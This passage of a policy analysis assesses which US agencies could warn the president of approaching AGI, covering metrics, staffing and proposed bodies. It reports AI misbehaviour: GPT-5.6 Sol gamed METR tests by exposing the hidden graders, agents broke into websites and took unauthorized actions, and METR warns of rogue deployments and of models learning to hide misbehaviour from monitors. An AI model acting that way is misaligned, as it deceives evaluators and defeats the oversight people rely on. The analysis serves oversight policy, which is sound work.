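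The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. In September 2026, after AI agents hacked into public websites, the sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its election recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before January 2027.

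Hawley has since promised another bill, which would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A government test report could help prove that a company knew, so the bill could make companies more reluctant to volunteer for tests. Compulsory testing would therefore matter more if the bill became law.

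Other members of Congress prefer the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill in June 2026 that would give CAISI a basis in law, authorize $100 million a year for it, and have it evaluate AI systems and monitor AI progress. The Energy Department would help set up a shared testbed.

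### What the laboratories lack

The most obvious objection is that the laboratories are best at nuclear and physical science. A physicist who can find a flaw in a bomb design may not be able to tell whether a language model's sudden skill at programming is a real advance or the result of training on the test questions. The laboratories would also have as much trouble as the other agencies hiring people who have trained frontier models.

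Defenders can point out that the laboratories already test AI outside the nuclear field. In April 2026 the department announced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which Lawrence Livermore helped develop. Power companies and others can upload a model, attack it, and compare how easily it and other models can be manipulated, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. But that work measures how secure a model is, not how close it is to AGI.

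Ten laboratories were also founding members of CAISI's testing taskforce, so their scientists can already contribute their knowledge of weapons to another agency's tests. This makes the laboratories useful to a warning office, but not the best place for one.

Another objection is that the laboratories and their contractors work slowly with companies. Sixteen months passed between the start of the NNSA's tests of Claude and the announcement of the classifier. Biden seems to have anticipated delays, because in 2024 he ordered the department to create technical and legal tools for quickly transferring models to its facilities. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would spare officials much of the negotiation by making companies hand over their models. But it wouldn't speed up the department's own contracting, and the laboratories would need money for the extra work.

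The laboratories' security record is also a concern, because the bill would let the department collect the weights of the world's most valuable AI models. In 1998 President Clinton reorganized the department's intelligence work because he feared that China had penetrated the weapons laboratories. The reorganization created separate offices, which Congress and the department later merged. The department now has counterintelligence staff in 15 field offices. Even so, having testers examine some models on the companies' own computers would be safer than storing copies of all of them at a laboratory.

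The department's link to daily White House decisions is weaker than ODNI's. The head of its intelligence office reports to the energy secretary, who is also responsible for matters such as the power grid and nuclear weapons. However, the office runs an operations center that can exchange top-secret messages with the White House at any hour. That would help if people lost control of an AI system, but officials would first have to agree on who at the White House should expect such a message and what it should contain.

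### A department that promotes AI

The Energy Department also has a large stake in AI's success. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2024) calls the Genesis Mission "a defining moment in American history." Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help to the mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 70 organizations have joined the mission's consortium. Because the department depends on AI companies for its largest science program, it is no longer very distant from the commercial market.

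The department also needs Congress to keep funding the Genesis Mission. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and in November a Senate draft recommended at most $467.8 million for Genesis work. Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission. He has also had to deny that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). An energy secretary seeking money for Genesis could be tempted to soften a warning that the AI at its center had become dangerous.

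The government has had this problem before, with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and critics complained that it put promotion first. Congress dissolved the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

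One reply is that warning doesn't require the power to regulate, and a department that uses AI every day may notice changes that an outside regulator would miss. The intelligence office is also separate from Gil's science office. The energy secretary needs the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence to appoint the intelligence office's head, and must consult the Director before removing one. These protections would make it harder to silence a warning, though the secretary still oversees both offices. Congress could strengthen them by requiring the intelligence office to send any AGI warning to the president, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretary at the same time.

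## The case for a new joint center

Each office described so far lacks something another has. A joint center would bring together people from ODNI, the NSA, CAISI and the Energy Department to judge the evidence as a whole.

Combining the agencies' findings could justify a warning when no single finding would. In the earlier example, the NSA learns of a new model's hacking skill, CAISI of its ability to work unattended for days, and intelligence analysts of a foreign attempt to steal it. Suppose the chance that the model's maker will reach AGI within a year starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and that each finding is three times as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't. An office that knew only its own finding would put the chance at about 6%, below the 10% warning threshold used earlier. Someone who knew all three would multiply the odds by 27 and get about 36%.

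That calculation assumes the findings are independent. If the foreign service wants the model only because it has heard how well the model hacks, the attempted theft adds no evidence beyond the NSA's finding, and the chance is about 16%. An analyst has to see both reports to notice this overlap.

### The coordination hub

In its January 2026 report on the Capitol forum, the Federation of American Scientists suggested a government-wide hub for the risks of advanced AI. The hub's staff would collect threat reports from the agencies, analyze new risks, and help officials plan and rehearse their responses to emergencies. For example, an exercise could test whether officials know whom to call at the White House if a company reports late on a Friday that it can't stop one of its own AI agents.

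The hub would focus on coordination and leave standards and technical tests to existing offices. It would not direct AI development. Speakers at the forum doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI could work, because private companies around the world do most of the research, much of it in the open. They preferred that the government track companies' work and prepare for several outcomes.

The proposal has fairly weak backing. The Federation of American Scientists listed the hub as one of six options "for discussion purposes" and said participants had not necessarily endorsed them. It did not settle who would run the hub, which department would house it, or who would receive its warnings. The proposal names the National Counterterrorism Center as a partial model but does not explain which parts to copy.

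### What the counterterrorism center offers as a model

President George W. Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in August 2004, after the 9/11 Commission found that several agencies held pieces of evidence about the attacks but had not combined them. Congress wrote the center into law that December. Its analysts combine the government's intelligence on terrorism, except intelligence that concerns only domestic terrorists.

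One tool for this is a shared database of known and suspected international terrorists. Agencies send in names and reports, and the center passes some of the information to the FBI-run office that keeps the terrorist watchlist. An AI center could similarly keep a file of every agency's findings on each leading model and each foreign laboratory.

Files on AI models would be harder to maintain than files on terrorists. Two agencies can usually tell from names, birth dates and passports that they are writing about the same person. But a company can change a model several times under one name, or use it internally under a code name that officials never hear. The center would need companies to identify each version and to let one agency share confidential results with the others.

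Much of the counterterrorism center's staff is on loan from other agencies. An FBI analyst and a CIA analyst can work on the same case, and each knows what to look for in their own agency's files. The same arrangement would work well for AI. An NSA employee who saw an odd result in a CAISI test could check whether foreign hackers had been using the same technique.

The center's director also reports to the Director of National Intelligence on analysis and to the president on planning joint counterterrorism operations, but can't direct the agencies as they carry out those operations. The head of an AI center could report to the Director of National Intelligence about foreign laboratories and directly to the president about American ones. That would partly solve the problem that a breakthrough inside an American company falls outside the intelligence agencies' usual work.

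Even a well-designed center can miss an attack. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit with a bomb hidden in his underwear. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him weeks earlier, and the National Counterterrorism Center had his name in its database. Other reports suggested that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. Nobody connected the reports in time, and the plot failed only because the bomb malfunctioned.

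President Obama's review of the attempted airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009 found that the agencies had enough information to uncover the plot but had not made anyone responsible for following up the most serious leads. The National Counterterrorism Center then created a group to pursue such leads. An AI center would need a named person responsible for each worrying report from the start.

A larger difference is that in 2001 the government already had many of the pieces. With AI, the companies have most of them.

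### A weekly council with the companies

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes an "AI risks council" in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Oman Observer opinion article that may have appeared first in an American newspaper. Technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet weekly with the government's top intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including intelligence about Chinese models.

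The council would then identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signs and consider what the government should do if it were true. After each meeting, it would produce a classified assessment of the main scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in officials' knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government tests, start an emergency response, or take the most serious risks to the president.

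Easterly's plan is closer to a full warning system than the hub is, because it has a schedule, a recipient and someone accountable for the next step. She thinks it needs no new agency or law. Her precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA program in which technology companies and officials share information about threats and plan joint defenses. She calls the program imperfect but sees it as evidence that fierce competitors will cooperate on security.

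Companies' cooperation on software flaws is weaker evidence about whether they would share information on AGI. A flaw in widely used software threatens all of them, so they all gain from discussing it. An unreleased model that can do a researcher's job is a trade secret, and an OpenAI executive would be reluctant to describe one in front of Anthropic. The government could deal with this by hearing from each company separately before the joint meeting.

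The companies may also not know what to report. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there before Hugging Face contained them. Easterly notes that OpenAI didn't realize for several days that its agents were responsible. An OpenAI representative could have attended that week's meeting in good faith without reporting the break-in.

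Easterly supports her case with disasters that followed ignored warnings, including the September 11 attacks and the *Challenger* explosion. Her list leaves out warnings that came to nothing, so it can't show how often a worrying pattern is harmless. If the council had a 2% chance at each weekly meeting of treating a harmless pattern as an emergency, it would have about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

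Her official's power to order tests would make this more tolerable. If an unnecessary test does one-hundredth as much harm as missing a real danger, the threshold formula gives about 1%, so the official should order tests even on fairly weak evidence. He could wait for much stronger evidence before telling the president that a Chinese laboratory had pulled ahead.

### The Super Intelligence Force

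The Super Intelligence Force is the closest existing body to a joint center. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

The vice president and the defense secretary are members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, take part from outside the government, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

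These members have the authority to get agencies to cooperate, but they may lack technical depth. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes Clayton as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator who has also worked in cybersecurity, not an AI researcher. His vice chairs came from business and law.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its 120 days end on February 12, 2027, if counted from that meeting, or on February 1 if counted from Trump's announcement on October 4. Members divided the work as follows, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

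| Work | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response committee | Michael | Ways for AI companies to send the government early warnings and notices of incidents |
| Critical infrastructure committee | Kupor | Risks to essential systems |
| Law enforcement and responsibility committee | Ferguson | Coordination among the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies |
| Accord working group | Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | Carrying out the companies' voluntary safety accord |
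| Risk study by the president's science advisers | Sacks | Cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" |

Michael's committee matters most for warning. The White House wants companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and "other issues." Nearly all of these are things that have gone wrong, so a company whose model took over most of its research without causing an accident might have nothing to report. Michael could close this gap by requesting notice when a model reaches certain abilities, even if nothing has gone wrong.

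The force's first case was an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to New York Times reporting relayed in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The force's leaders warned all AI companies that they will not tolerate late notification (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The applications did little harm, but the case gave the force a chance to find out who notifies whom, and how quickly.

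Reports differ on how far the force might go to make companies comply. The charter gives industry the main responsibility for managing risk and limits the force to proposing improvements under existing powers, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Hindustan Times. It also proposes studying whether companies should have a legal duty to report security failures, according to media reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has said the force is considering mandatory reporting, though its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The force could study a legal duty and leave it to Congress to enact one.

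Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he chaired from 2017 to 2020, as one model for managing AI's risks. Public companies have to tell investors about many major events within four business days. A similar rule could cover an AI company whose models had taken over an agreed share of its research. That deadline would be soon enough for reporting such a change, but far too late for reporting that an AI agent had escaped.

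The force also combines requests for information with law enforcement. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. Participants at the Capitol forum had wanted companies to be able to report problems without fear of unclear or punitive responses. But because Ferguson, the force's vice chair, can investigate a company, its lawyers may advise it to disclose as little as possible to the force.

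On December 3, members of the force met representatives of six companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to announce, by the end of the month, controls to keep their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by January 31, 2027 to review their compliance with the accord. These reviews could give a warning office useful evidence, but the milestones the White House announced did not include sending the results to the government.

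Trump told the force to keep the United States ahead in AI but has not publicly told it to warn him about AGI. The goal of staying ahead may make an alarming conclusion less welcome. But the force answers to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so Clayton could take a warning straight to the president. That makes the force a plausible starting point for a permanent center.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

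The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee is also a joint body. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the secretary of defense to set it up by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its duties include analyzing how AI might develop toward AGI, assessing adversaries' progress, and working out how the military should adopt and oversee such systems.

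The committee's duties are closer to forecasting AGI than any task Trump has publicly assigned to the Super Intelligence Force. The secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, around the time the force's report is due. If the same analysts read both reports, they could compare the military's forecast with what the companies have told Michael.

The committee would be poorly suited to handle warning alone. Its members are senior officials with demanding jobs, it focuses on the Pentagon's needs, and it expires at the end of 2027. It also has no special access to AI companies' unreleased models.

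### Would another body help?

A new center could make the confusion worse. If a company found in December 2026 that its model could break into the software that runs power stations, it might call CAISI, the NSA, CISA, Michael's committee or Gold Eagle, a program the White House (2026) launched in July to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It coordinates the department's AI investigations and is its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

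A joint center would reduce this confusion only if the president made it the first point of contact and required the other offices to share what they learned with it. The counterterrorism center had an advantage because it absorbed the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, which Bush had set up a year earlier, instead of operating alongside it.

A joint center for AI would be harder to staff than the one for terrorism was. The CIA and the FBI could lend analysts from large workforces, but CAISI's budget would cover 40 people at most. Lending five would remove at least an eighth of the staff who produce the test results the center needs.

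Borrowed staff are also easy to send home, as Pulte showed at ODNI in June. Even while they stay, their careers may depend on the agency that lent them. An NSA employee who thinks the NSA's benchmark is misleading might hesitate to say so in a report to the president. A center with its own budget could hire a small permanent team to write the judgments and use borrowed specialists for advice.

The Super Intelligence Force will expire in February 2027 unless the administration acts, and few AI researchers would leave a good job for a post that might last four months. Its charter reportedly allows an extension or a transfer of its work to an existing agency. Representative Lori Trahan has criticized the force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress.

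A center that starts as a temporary body can still become permanent, however. The Terrorist Threat Integration Center opened in 2003 without a law of its own, and by the end of 2004 Congress had made its successor permanent by law. But Congress acted after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people and a commission that both parties took seriously. An AI center might have to win support before any comparable disaster.

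The remaining objection is that a joint center would collect no intelligence and test no models. This could let its analysts judge the NSA's and the Energy Department's evidence more freely, since they would have no hacking tool or science program to protect. But they could also be left waiting for that evidence, as the counterterrorism center was when the FBI withheld intelligence in 2025.

Easterly would give her White House official the power to order further tests, which would help when agencies are slow. The president could also require agencies to answer the center's questions within a day. Neither measure would force a company to show the government its model.

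## What a warning office would have to measure, and who could measure it

The power to order more tests is useful only if some office can run them and understand the results. One way to compare the candidate agencies' technical depth is to ask which signs of approaching AGI each could interpret.

The Federation of American Scientists named a few broad signs of AGI and left the agencies to choose signposts that officials can observe. Nine indicators would cover most of what officials need. The last two columns are judgments based on each office's mandate and record. A joint center would get most of its data from other offices, so it appears only once.

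| Indicator | Data needed | Who holds the data | Who could best obtain it | Who could best interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computing power abroad | Chip shipments, electricity use, satellite images | Foreign companies, chip suppliers, intelligence agencies | NIC, through the agencies | Energy Department laboratories |
| New computing power at home | Numbers of chips and what companies use them for | AI, cloud and power companies | Energy Department | Energy Department laboratories |
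| Gains in efficiency | Computing needed to reach a fixed score | AI companies | CAISI for published models, NIC for secret foreign ones | CAISI and the laboratories |
| Unexplained secrecy or movement of researchers | Publications, job changes, travel | Public sources, intelligence agencies | NIC | NIC, with CAISI's help |
| Length of tasks that models finish alone | Results on long tasks that are new to the models | Testers, AI companies | CAISI | CAISI |
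| Overall pace of improvement | Scores of released and unreleased models over time | AI companies | CAISI | CAISI |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Work records, staff interviews, computing logs | AI companies | CAISI, if companies let it in | CAISI |
| Jumps in cyber capability | Hacking tests without safeguards, evidence from real attacks | AI companies, NSA, victims | NSA | NSA |
| Unauthorized actions by AI agents | Activity logs, incident reports | AI companies, victims | Super Intelligence Force, if companies report to it | NSA and CAISI |

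CAISI appears most often, but mainly in rows where the companies hold the data.

### Computing power, efficiency and secrecy

The physical traces of a large data center don't show how a company divides its chips between serving customers, training new models and running experiments.

An office that watched only computing power would also have missed one of the biggest changes of 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training had not caused the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

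Another possible cause is greater efficiency, which lets a company reach the same score with less computing. The company can measure this directly by training small models with its old and new methods. An outsider has to infer it from the progress that growth in computing doesn't explain.

Suppose that a model's score rises steadily with the logarithm of computing power multiplied by efficiency. Suppose also that computing power normally grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so that the product grows 12-fold. If the scores start rising *r* times as fast while computing power grows as before, efficiency must be growing each year by a factor of

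12^*r* / 4.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known website, reports that METR's estimates of *r* include 1.9, from the scores of Anthropic's models alone, and 1.4, when it added other developers' models. With these invented growth rates, the first estimate implies that efficiency is growing about 28-fold a year and the second about 8-fold, so a modest disagreement about the pace becomes a large one about efficiency. Any tuning of models to the benchmarks would also look like efficiency gains.

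Secrecy has worked as an indicator before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin, correctly arguing that they were probably working on a bomb.

Silence from an AI company means less, because AI companies routinely protect their methods. Anthropic removed from METR's November report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. A company would have reason to withhold commercially sensitive evidence whether or not AGI was near.

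A sudden change in one place would be a better sign. For example, a Chinese company's lead authors might all stop publishing in the same month and move to a military institute. The National Intelligence Council could learn of the move, but it would need someone who knew the technical literature to explain why those researchers mattered.

### Timing the tasks

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the estimated time people need for tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

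The measure is useful for warning because an AI that can automate research has to carry out long projects without help. In a paper for the September 2025 forum at the Capitol, a Federation of American Scientists official wrote that the best systems could complete software tasks more than two hours long, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the length would have been a little over four hours by April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had revised its tests in the meantime, which explains part of the gap.

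METR couldn't say how much more than 16 hours. Mythos Preview was "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The arithmetic explains why. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which one can write as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. If *β* is 1, its horizon is 64 hours. If *β* is 2, the horizon is 32 hours, and if *β* is 0.5, it is 256 hours. Testers estimate *β* largely from the tasks that the model fails, and a very strong model fails few.

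METR (2026) ran into a second problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software for running agents. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

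| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because METR had no data on several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the cheating attempts.

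Each value measures something somewhat different. An employer who wants honest work would care most about the 11.3 hours. A security official might worry about the cheating, since exposing a hidden test takes some hacking skill. But stealing the answer to a 100-hour task doesn't show that a model could do the task.

METR considered none of the three values robust. Using the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI shared, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment was sensible, and it came from people who knew which numbers to distrust. An office without such people might have reported 11 or 270 hours to the president.

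Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but someone has to measure how long people take to do them. If an office wrote 50 new tasks of about 100 hours each and paid three people to attempt each one, it would need 15,000 hours of skilled work. At $100 an hour, that comes to $1.5 million, or 15% of CAISI's yearly budget. The tasks might also soon become too easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years.

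An office could also test models on its own staff's work. In November 2026 the research organization Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its index of AI capability, on real tasks from its staff's jobs. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Meeting that standard would have been a stronger sign of AGI than another high score. CAISI could do the same with its own evaluators' tasks, which a company would have trouble training a model to pass.

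### How much of the research AI does

The share of AI research done by AI is probably the most important indicator in the table, and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives the company's own figures, using a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

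Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and worked fully autonomously in none. Anthropic got these figures by examining Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

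The 26% figure doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35. The work where AI collaborates may matter more. Suppose Claude makes people ten times as fast on the 26% it leads and twice as fast on another 64% where it collaborates, and doesn't help with the remaining 10%. The work then takes 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.446 of the old time, a speed-up of about 2.2. An office that tracked only the share AI leads would miss most of this speed-up.

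Faster staff don't necessarily mean faster progress either, because researchers also wait for experiments that need computing power. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be "roughly an order of magnitude larger" to double the overall pace of progress. That implies staff working about 40 times as fast, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about 5 times would be enough. An official would have thought a doubling was close if they trusted Redwood's estimate, but far off if they trusted Anthropic's.

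METR's November findings support Redwood's position more than Anthropic's. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reported. This was double what they had reported for an earlier model, Mythos 5. The pace of improvement had also roughly doubled, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

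The self-reports are weak evidence, though, because they came from informal polls and interviews. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the sample size and the wording of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

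The benchmark evidence is better, but it depends on the analyst's choices. In METR's analysis, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one, was growing 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reported that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's models may also have been less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case their earlier scores would understate their ability.

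The date at which an analyst looks for a change matters just as much. In the spring Anthropic estimated the growth of the index before and after the release of different models, according to Forecasting AI Futures' blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Growth had risen 1.86-fold if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it changed with Opus 4.6. The second figure is higher because the period after Opus 4.6 was short and included the jump to Mythos Preview. A warning office should choose its method before it sees the scores, for the same reason it chooses its indicators in advance.

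Even people with nearly the same data can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that its models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks these models may have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration," as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). A government office would need staff who could make this judgment without relying on the company's.

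### What tests before release miss

Anthropic's acceleration came from models that were available to its researchers but not to commercial customers. METR's report called three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training those three between July and October 2026.

Pre-release testing covers only models that developers plan to release, so if Anthropic kept Model 3 for internal use, the government might never test it. An analyst who looked only at public models would also misjudge the trend. According to thezvi, someone could reasonably conclude from the public scores that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models' scores rule that out.

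Anthropic publishes some information about its internal models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, thezvi writes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. But the company's report covered events only up to July 15. At twice the old pace of progress, a month-old report is as out of date as a two-month-old report used to be.

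Some dangers also depend on where a company uses a model. In the spring of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Whether they could succeed depends partly on which passwords they hold and how closely the company watches them. A tester who uses the model through an online service can check neither. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

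METR's work at Anthropic is the best available example of what such access involves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it. A government office with cleared staff could include the same evidence in a classified warning, so secrecy would be less of a problem for the president than it was for METR's readers. The office would first need the company's consent or a legal power to see the evidence.

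### Counting unauthorized actions

AI agents' unauthorized actions should be easier to count than research progress, because computers record what agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). Software screened every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 that month.

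This number would double if Anthropic used twice as many agents and would rise if Anthropic made its screening stricter, so it isn't a count of dangerous acts. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them, Mint reported. An outside office would therefore want to know what was in those 50 and how the systems had chosen them.

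A drop in detected misbehavior could also be a bad sign. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehavior were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, since they might have learned to hide it.

A warning office could partly correct for missed incidents by planting fake ones and measuring how many the monitors catch. If they catch a fraction *d* of the planted incidents and find *n* real ones, the true number is about *n*/*d*. For example, if they find 30 real incidents and catch 60% of the planted ones, the estimate is 50. This works only if real incidents are about as easy to spot as planted ones, and a deceptive agent would try to make its own harder to spot. NSA staff would be well suited to designing the planted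 incidents because they have experience looking for hidden intruders.

Other evidence comes from outside the company. Epoch AI reported in November that agents had attempted exploits on its website in October during a third party's evaluation. A victim can report an attack even when the developer hasn't noticed that its agents were responsible.

Officials could also watch what a company does after an incident. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and temporarily stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company is unlikely to do that over something it considers trivial, so such a response is better evidence of how seriously it takes an incident than a public statement of concern.

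### People, pay and computers

The public evidence on the candidates' technical staff is uneven. The figures for ODNI and the NSA cover whole agencies and don't show how many people there could evaluate a frontier model.

| Candidate | Staff | Computing for AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| NIC and the rest of ODNI | About 1,300 in all of ODNI in June 2026, and fewer by July | Would depend on other agencies |
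| NSA | Cut by about 2,000 in 2025; still has many cyber specialists | Short of the newest chips, like the Pentagon |
| CAISI | At most about 40 on its current budget, in six technical teams | Rented cloud servers and companies' online services |
| Energy Department laboratories | Large scientific staff; few published details on AI testers | Government-owned supercomputers |
| New joint center | Borrowed from the other offices | None of its own at first |

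A small office could staff regular studies of AI companies, though it would be a large commitment. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If CAISI studied each of the five companies it has agreements with twice a year, it would need about 275 person-weeks a year, or six people working full time. This estimate is optimistic because METR's staff had years of experience and had already built many of their own tools.

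CAISI would have more trouble hiring such people. Federal rules limit most civil servants to roughly $200,000 a year, far less than an experienced researcher can earn at a leading AI company. The contractors that run the Energy Department's laboratories can set pay more freely, which gives the laboratories an advantage over CAISI and the NSA.

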